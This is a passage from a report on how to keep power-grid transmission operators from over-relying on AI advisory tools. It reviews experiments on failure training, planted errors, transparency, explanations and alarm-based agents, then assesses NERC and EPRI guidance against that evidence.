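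## What keeps operators checking automated advice?

Operators check advice when they think it might be wrong and a check is quick enough to be worth making. Most safeguards target one of these two conditions. Researchers have tested them mainly on students and online volunteers, and sometimes on pilots, ship's navigators and nuclear crews, but apparently never on transmission operators.

### Letting trainees see the tool fail

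The easiest safeguard is to tell operators that the tool can be wrong. All the students who used an aid in the Berlin experiments heard this warning, and many still followed a wrong diagnosis. Seeing the aid fail worked better. Manzey and colleagues found that one early failure cut by more than three quarters the share of students who accepted a later wrong diagnosis.

But trainees have to see the right kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students on the same simulated life-support system and excluded one who didn't follow instructions. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults to half of the students, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The aid reported all ten faults to the other half.

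In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% didn't notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, about a fifth of each group failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training.

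None of this helped against wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with nearly equal numbers from each group. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, showed the opposite pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training made students check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

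The groups were small, so either experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a utility that trains operators only on false overload warnings should not expect them to question an empty contingency list. Training should also include a missed overload and a wrong remedy.

Trainers also have to avoid making operators distrust a good tool. An aid that fails on two of ten training faults looks far worse than one that is wrong once in 200 times, so trainers should explain afterwards how often the real tool fails. Training cannot eliminate automation bias, but it did reduce it in the Berlin experiment. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* understates that reduction by concluding that training cannot prevent the bias.

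### Practice without the tool, and planted errors

An operator who can no longer work out a remedy has little to compare the tool's remedy with. A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that such skill can fade quickly. After four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the share of examinations done without it in which doctors found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

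In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Transmission operators could practise the equivalent skills by solving an overload with the recommender switched off. This would take simulator time, which is scarce for people who work 12-hour shifts.

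Planted errors bring some of this training into ordinary work. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener about them, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

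Suppose a tool is wrong in one recommendation out of 200. If the utility also planted an error in one out of 50, and revealed it as soon as the operator accepted or rejected the recommendation, the share of operators who saw no errors in their first 100 recommendations would fall from 61% to about 8%. The planted advice would have to stay on a study console, so that accepting it could not switch anything on the live grid. The planted errors should be wrong remedies, never invented emergencies, or operators may start to dismiss real emergencies as tests. No utility appears to have published a trial of this method.

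### Displays that reveal what the automation is doing

"Transparency" has two opposite meanings in engineering. It can mean that a system works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it, or that the user can see what it is doing and why. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the first. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots struggled against software they couldn't understand. Hidden automation isn't always a mistake, though, since electronic stability control in cars also works unseen and saves many lives.

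The best tests of showing operators what automation is doing come from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems, and crews performed better. In the third, software carried out whole procedures and its own displays showed its work, but the benefit did not reappear.

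An ML advisory that plans a sequence of switching actions is more like the procedure software than a valve controller. Designers can't assume that transparency will help with such tools, although one failure to replicate doesn't prove that it is useless.

Results from other fields are mixed too. In a prominent design model developed for the US military, the display shows the software's goals, then its reasoning, then the predicted outcome. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this model and found some gains in performance and trust, but little or no effect on situation awareness. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system for ships. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory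 Control* reports that transparency in this setting affected awareness and performance but not workload.

More information can also make operators' work harder. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparent displays overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. For a grid tool, it may be enough to show the few inputs the advice depends on. A message such as "Assumes line 3 is in service; its meter reads 0" takes seconds to read and would expose the wrong breaker status between Seattle and Renton.

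### Stated confidence and explanations

A confidence figure should help operators decide which advice to check first. In a 2006 simulator study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and more often reversed a first response that proved wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI model's predictions but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can correct a model's doubtful answers only if they have relevant knowledge that isn't built into the model.

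The confidence figure is also only as reliable as the tool's input data. If a breaker signal wrongly shows line 3 in service, the tool may still report 99% confidence in its advice, because the figure doesn't account for errors in the signal.

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. However, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

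The two results are compatible. Suppose the tool wrongly treats line 3 as out. The explanation "Raise generation at Renton, because losing line 1 would load line 2 to 133%" sounds reasonable but repeats the error. The explanation "This result depends on line 3 being out, but its meter reads 50" gives the operator something to check. Language models can write fluent explanations of the first kind for almost any advice, so designers should test explanations on both right and wrong advice.

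### Judging before seeing the advice

Another safeguard is to make operators commit to an answer before the tool shows its own. They can then compare the two answers, and they also get practice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first. These designs asked people for a decision before showing the AI's, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. They reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

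Making a judgment before seeing the advice can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

A rough estimate may be enough for grid operators to check a recommendation. Before opening it, an operator could note which line is at risk and roughly how heavily it would be loaded. In the Seattle–Renton training case, a mental estimate of 140% would support the computed 134.8%, but if the computed figure were 75%, the operator would look for the cause of the difference. The estimate might take half a minute for two parallel lines but many minutes for an unfamiliar part of the network, where it is also least reliable.

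### Several options instead of one answer

Tim Miller argued in 2023 that decision aids should stop making recommendations and then defending them. In what he calls evaluative AI, the tool gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering, and the person decides. Comparing options requires people to think about the problem, rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation. TenneT's GridOptions applies this idea, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues state that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

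Thao Le, Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that people given evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation, but also rejected good advice slightly more often. The participants weren't grid operators, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on operators. TenneT's own evaluation contained no bad options for its eight operators to catch.

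The argument has a weakness that matters on a grid, because the same model usually produces all the options. Suppose line 3 is out of service but the tool's model shows it in service. Lines 1 and 2 each carry 75 units and have a limit of 100. The tool offers three options and calculates how each would affect line 2 if line 1 tripped.

| Option | Predicted load on line 2 | True load |
|---|---|---|
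| Do nothing | 75% | 150% |
| Raise generation at Renton by 30 units | 60% | 120% |
| Raise generation at Renton by 60 units | 45% | 90% |

All three options look safe, and the first, doing nothing, is free. An operator who compared them carefully would probably choose it, although it is the worst of the three. Comparing options helps when the hard part is weighing cost against risk, but it doesn't reveal an error that all the options share.

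A tool that ranks options can also turn them back into a recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that finds remedies for an overload in under three seconds and presents them in ranked order. The operator can simulate each remedy before choosing, but a busy operator could take the top one without simulating any.

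In the same work, Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast, then tested them with different amounts of wind power. More than three quarters of the plans still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse. If the display marked those plans, operators would have a reason to reject an option that looked best under the original forecast.

Having operators and software generate options together may also worsen performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber found that performance was worse when people and a system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. GridOptions avoids this by generating the options itself. TenneT's newer design, in which the operator and software take turns building a plan, is closer to joint generation, so it needs testing with operators before anyone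 assumes that more dialogue is better.

### An AI that has to predict its own failure

RTE tried a more active approach in its 2021 competition, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Software agents ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, while an "opponent" disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent predicted that it would lose control, it could send an alarm naming one of three areas. The idea is that operators need not supervise every action if the agent reliably alerts them when they need to take over.

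Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. This stopped agents from sending alarms constantly. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal.

| What happened | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout, alarm 35 minutes before, right area | 100 |
| Blackout, alarm 35 minutes before, wrong area | 67 |
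| Blackout, alarm 20 minutes before, wrong area | 43 |
| Blackout, no valid alarm | −200 |

The published formula subtracts points in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, but the individual results fit a squared distance instead:

S = 100 × [1 − ((35 − t) / 25)²] × F

Here *t* is the warning time in minutes, and *F* is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. An agent that let the grid collapse without raising an alarm received −200.

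The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts. Its alarms for the other three came only ten minutes before the collapse, too late to count. The runner-up gave a valid alarm before four of its eight. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while guessing would have got about three right.

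False alarms were common. The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day over an estimated 132 simulated days, roughly 83 in total, and correctly predicted five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable warnings of danger that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have seen about 16 other alarms for each one that correctly predicted a blackout.

A more capable agent's failures can be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for a capable one. Simulating further line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The capable agent solved the easy problems, so its remaining failures were complicated.

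RTE used different scoring in 2023, when agents had to say in advance which line losses they might not survive. According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, an agent that blacked out within an hour of losing a line scored −10 if it had given no alert and +2 if it had. An agent that survived scored +1 if it had stayed silent and −1 if it had given an alert. If *p* is the chance of a blackout after the loss, an alert scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and silence scores −10*p* + (1 − *p*). An alert is therefore better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The rules favor alerts even when most of them would be false, which is sensible if a missed blackout is far worse than an interruption.

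*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, reports an alert score of 61 for its agent, against 49 and 47 for the next two. The score doesn't show how many failures the agent predicted. No operators took part in either edition of the competition, so nobody has tested whether 35 minutes is long enough for them to take over, or whether they would stop checking whenever the agent raised no alarm.

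### Which safeguards would survive an alarm flood?

Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards in an alarm flood on a grid. People check automation least when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in a flood, so results from calmer conditions may not carry over. Jamieson and Skraaning say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance.

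In an alarm flood, the safeguards that take time during the decision would probably fail first. An operator who receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes is unlikely to write down an estimate, read an explanation and compare three options, and requiring these steps would delay urgent action. Planted errors should stop during a flood. Failure training and practice without the tool are more likely to help because they take place beforehand, but the operator still needs a check that takes seconds.

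A warning could help if it came before the alarm flood. In the competition, though, agents often failed soon after losing an important line, and in those cases their alarms came too late. The opponent also never attacked two lines at once, though a storm might hit both. The attention budget counted only the agent's own alarms, but in a real control room, EMS alarms may already have used up the operator's attention. The warning would therefore need a fixed place on the display, away from the scrolling list.

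The most robust safeguard in an alarm flood may be one that requires no action from the operator. Software could compare each breaker status with the line's meter reading, withhold any advice based on conflicting data, and display a short notice that it has done so. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that missing advice did much less harm than wrong advice, so it would be worth losing some advice to avoid showing wrong advice. But the check would catch only the data faults its designers had foreseen, and in a storm that damaged many data links it might withhold most of the advice.

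## What do NERC and EPRI advise, and does the evidence support it?

Utilities are choosing AI tools before anyone has tested these safeguards on transmission operators, so for now they have to rely on advice from industry bodies. In North America, this comes mainly from NERC, which can turn its advice into mandatory standards if regulators agree, and EPRI, which can only make recommendations.

### NERC's human performance programme

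In the power industry, "human performance" means work to prevent human error and limit the harm it causes. NERC holds an annual conference on it with the US Department of Energy and the North American Transmission Forum, an association of transmission companies. The eighth, held in Atlanta in 2019, drew more than 400 people from over 180 organisations, according to T&D World's *Leveraging the Grid's Human Vulnerabilities to Improve Reliability*. Attendees included line workers, firefighters, psychologists and aviation engineers. NERC's regional bodies also hold their own events. ReliabilityFirst's *Human Performance Workshop* announces the ninth annual workshop, planned for August 2026, for a wide audience that includes control room staff and the people who support their software.

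NERC also has a voluntary guideline for the control room, *Situational Awareness for the System Operator*. NERC's *Agenda MSA Conference 2024* (2024), for its October conference on monitoring and situation awareness, lists a 40-minute talk on machine learning in real-time operations. The speaker was Mike Legatt, whose company, ResilientGrid, makes control-room software.

ReliabilityFirst's *Human Performance* explains that two of the organisation's teams look for human causes after a disturbance, one that analyses events and one that enforces the reliability standards. NERC's event reviews use cause codes adapted from the Department of Energy. The categories include individual human performance, design and engineering, equipment, management and organisation, communication, and training. Within the individual category, reviewers distinguish between slips in a familiar task, applying the wrong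 rule, and reasoning badly about an unfamiliar problem.

The 2018 incident in which an engineer disabled half of a company's contingency lists could fit several of these codes. The engineer made a slip, but the software let someone running a study change live settings, and nobody had set up an alarm for disabled lists. A reviewer could reasonably assign one code for the individual and two for design, which is more useful than a verdict of "human error" because a utility can fix the software.

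### Does human error cause 80% of incidents?

A common claim is that human error causes up to 80% of incidents, and similar figures appear in many industries. In slides for the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation, Dawes (2012) calls human error the primary cause of 60% to 90% of major accidents and incidents in complex systems, and adds that many of the errors result from poor system design. Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft* gives a range of 21% to 68%. This threefold difference for one kind of machine is probably due largely to different definitions of human error.

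The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) attributes about 80% of events to human error, but then divides that share. About 70% of it comes from weaknesses in the organisation, such as a bad procedure written years earlier, and about 30% from the individual who was doing the job. Mistakes by individuals on the job would therefore account for

0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

or about a quarter of events. Only some of those people would be control-room operators, since the category also includes technicians and maintenance crews. None of these figures comes from a count of transmission control-room incidents, so 80% is no estimate of how often transmission operators cause trouble.

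Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would be a poor argument for replacing operators' judgement with software, because incident reviews seldom record the disturbances that operators contain. As an invented example, suppose operators face 1,000 disturbances a year and contain 990. The other ten become incidents, eight of which involve an operator's mistake. Human error then "causes" 80% of incidents, although operators mishandled fewer than 1% of disturbances. Software that took over and mishandled 2% would produce 20 incidents, twice as many, though none would count as operator error.

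### NERC's white paper on AI

NERC's most direct advice on AI is a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which includes a chapter on human factors. The paper distinguishes three modes: active control, in which the software acts on the grid itself; co-pilot, in which it shares the work with the operator; and decision support, in which it supplies information or advice and the operator acts on it. Under this scheme, GridOptions and ACAT are decision support, while TenneT's design for a two-way tool is closer to a co-pilot.

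The scheme is easy to use, but the third mode is too broad. It covers both a tool that reports a heavily loaded line and a tool that recommends which generator to move. Onnasch and colleagues found harm most likely when a tool starts recommending actions, so a utility that gave both tools the same safeguards would overlook a difference in risk.

NERC advises operators to "trust but verify". The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify what to check, against which data, or for how long. If a tool made 60 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and a proper check took four minutes, checking them all would take four hours. If a storm brought 20 recommendations in one hour, the checks would take 80 minutes, so the operator would have to skip some. A workable rule would specify which recommendations always need a check and require the utility to measure how long a check takes. The Berlin experiments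 showed that repeating the slogan in training would not be enough.

The white paper also gives the operator the final say. This is sensible because the operator is responsible under NERC's standards, may have information the tool lacks, and can telephone the substation. But the right to refuse the tool's advice only helps if the operator can tell when to refuse. NERC acknowledges this problem when it warns that a human in the loop can be there in name only.

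A utility could look for this in its own records, but a simple count of rejections would mislead it. Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations in a year, of which ten are wrong. If operators reject none, they have accepted all ten errors. If they reject 100, or 5%, they appear to be exercising judgement. But if those 100 had nothing to do with which advice was wrong, operators would on average have caught only half an error:

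10 × (100 / 2,000) = 0.5

The useful comparison is between the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject and the share of right ones they reject. To calculate these shares, someone must later establish which recommendations were wrong.

NERC also included an industry survey in the paper. Such a survey can show which tools companies use or want, but not how well their operators catch a tool's mistakes, because companies rarely measure that.

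### Did early autopilots increase fatal crashes?

To support its caution, the white paper states that early autopilots increased fatal crashes, but the study it cites did not examine autopilots or crash rates. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, had 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots test software for planning airline routes.

Other sources give the claim little support. Chialastri, in a chapter on automation in aviation, says automation helped reduce the accident rate but also brought new types of accident. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists individual accidents and incidents that involved cockpit automation. In one, near Miami in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were preoccupied with an apparent landing-gear fault. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the function that held the aircraft's altitude.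 The crew didn't hear the altitude warning, and the aircraft crashed.

Such cases prove that automation can contribute to a fatal crash, but showing that it made crashes more common would require comparing accident rates with and without it. Suppose the rate fell from ten accidents per million flights to four with automation, and one of those four involved confusion about the autopilot. Investigators would have a new kind of accident to study even though flying had become much safer. NERC's claim would have been better supported if it had been only that automation creates new kinds of error.

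The study that NERC cited is nonetheless good evidence for a different part of the chapter. Smith and colleagues studied brittleness, the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate. Designers usually protect against it by leaving the final decision to a person. The researchers compared three versions of the planning tool and found that a recommendation shown early, while people were still working on the problem, could change how they understood the situation and judged the alternatives. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, who discuss the same experiment, report that users were better on average at finding fuel-efficient routes with the tool, but that some occasionally did worse when it was brittle.

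This is close to NERC's warning about a human in the loop in name only. The dispatchers and pilots had the final say, but the software had already influenced their judgement. They are also a better comparison for transmission operators than students are. An airline dispatcher works from forecasts, weighs cost against risk, and picks a plan that somebody else will mostly carry out. The comparison is imperfect, since a dispatcher choosing a route usually has more time than an operator who has just lost a line.

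### EPRI's control room of the future

EPRI's vision covers the whole control room, and Singhvi divides it into five areas: data and network models, software applications, process automation and AI, human factors, and the room itself with its desks and equipment. In the accompanying diagram, information passes through three stages: sense making, decision making and action making. At the decision stage, software would simulate the options and set out their risks and benefits. The diagram labels the process "human in the loop" and has routes for both manual and automatic action.

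Some of the advice is modest and easy to support. Operators would dictate entries they now type and ask an assistant to find a procedure. Mistakes in either task are usually simple to spot. The human-factors plans are more ambitious. EPRI wants operators to become forecasters who assess and reduce risk ahead of time, helped by displays and sounds designed around how they make decisions.

But the AI tools would increasingly do that forecasting too, so operators might get less practice at it, and EPRI's plan would depend heavily on training. Under the plan, "operational readiness centers" would replace simulators, but they would still need to be able to stage failures, including failures of the AI.

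EPRI's main human-factors requirement for language models is that operators should be able to verify the answers. Singhvi argues that organisations that need very high reliability can't accept nonsense answers to important questions, and wants references attached to each answer. This is more specific than "trust but verify" because the operator knows where to check. References would not solve the problem of the assistant leaving out alarms.

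Finding the source of forced oscillations, as one of EPRI's tools does, may be an easier place to begin with advice. Forced oscillations are repeated swings in power or voltage caused by a piece of equipment rather than by the grid's own natural dynamics. NERC advises companies to detect the oscillation, measure its frequency and size, find how far it extends, narrow down its location, and identify the equipment responsible. EPRI's software uses three methods to estimate the location, gives a confidence index, and indicates whether the source is inside the company's own territory. EPRI tested it on real events, including oscillations from a data centre, solar plants with batteries, and motors driving compressors.

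Those tests evaluated only the software, not how operators would use it. But an operator could quickly find out whether the tool's advice was right. If the tool identifies a solar plant as the source and the swings continue after the plant reduces its output, the tool is probably wrong. Operators could therefore learn within a few events how reliable the oscillation tool is. They can seldom check advice about a contingency this way.

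### Guidance since the white paper

Most of the newer documents add to NERC's white paper more than they revise it. In an industry talk, Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, describes AI as applied statistics that supports human decisions. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, covers uses of AI in utilities, their benefits and the assessment of consequences.

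ERCOT puts more weight on explanation. Its 2025 white paper observes that experts hesitate to trust machine learning when they can't see how it reaches a result, and describes several remedies. One, called SHAP, scores each input's contribution to the result. Another, the counterfactual explanation, identifies what change in the inputs would have led to a different result.

For a grid operator, the counterfactual looks more useful, because an explanation such as "With line 3 in service, no action would be needed" points to the one fact worth checking. The method doesn't help when a wrong breaker status makes the tool miss a problem, because the tool then makes no recommendation and the operator has no explanation to read.

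When ERCOT published the paper, its own uses of machine learning were more limited than its ambitions. The paper lists one tool that forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads and another that detects unusual market prices, but neither recommends switching actions to operators. ERCOT sees language models as promising supporting tools under expert oversight, but warns that they don't build in physical principles and have little training data from the industry.

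*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), bases its approach on principles from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. The principles include deference to expertise, close attention to current operations, and reluctance to simplify. Reluctance to simplify is hard to reconcile with using a language model to turn thirty alarms into one sentence.

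The research behind these principles consists mainly of case studies, including some of grid control rooms. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, for example, spent years observing CAISO's control room. Case studies of successful organisations can describe good habits in detail, but without a comparison group they can't show that the habits prevented accidents.

### Experiments, analogy and judgement

The advice from these bodies differs a good deal in how much evidence supports it.

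| Advice | Main basis | Strength for transmission operators |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has the final say (NERC) | Expert judgement | Sensible, but experiments elsewhere show that approval often lets errors through |
| Trust but verify (NERC) | Analogy with experiments on students | Good evidence that people need to check, weak evidence that telling them to is enough |
| Beware a human in the loop in name only (NERC) | Analogy with experiments on dispatchers, pilots and students | Fairly strong |
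| Attach references to answers (EPRI) | Expert judgement | Plausible, but untested on operators |
| Design displays around operators' decisions (EPRI) | Experiments, mostly on students | Moderate for finding a problem, weak for foreseeing one |
| Explain the advice (ERCOT) | Analogy with mixed experimental results | Depends on whether the explanation makes a check easier |
| Follow high-reliability principles (NLR) | Case studies | Useful as a guide to habits, weak as proof of their effect |

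NERC could use existing operator training to replace some of the analogies with direct evidence. Its training standard requires companies that have interconnection limits to give operators emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. If several companies added the same wrong recommendation to one of those sessions and pooled the results, they could reach the 59 operators needed to tell whether the miss rate is below 5%, without taking anyone off shift for a separate experiment.
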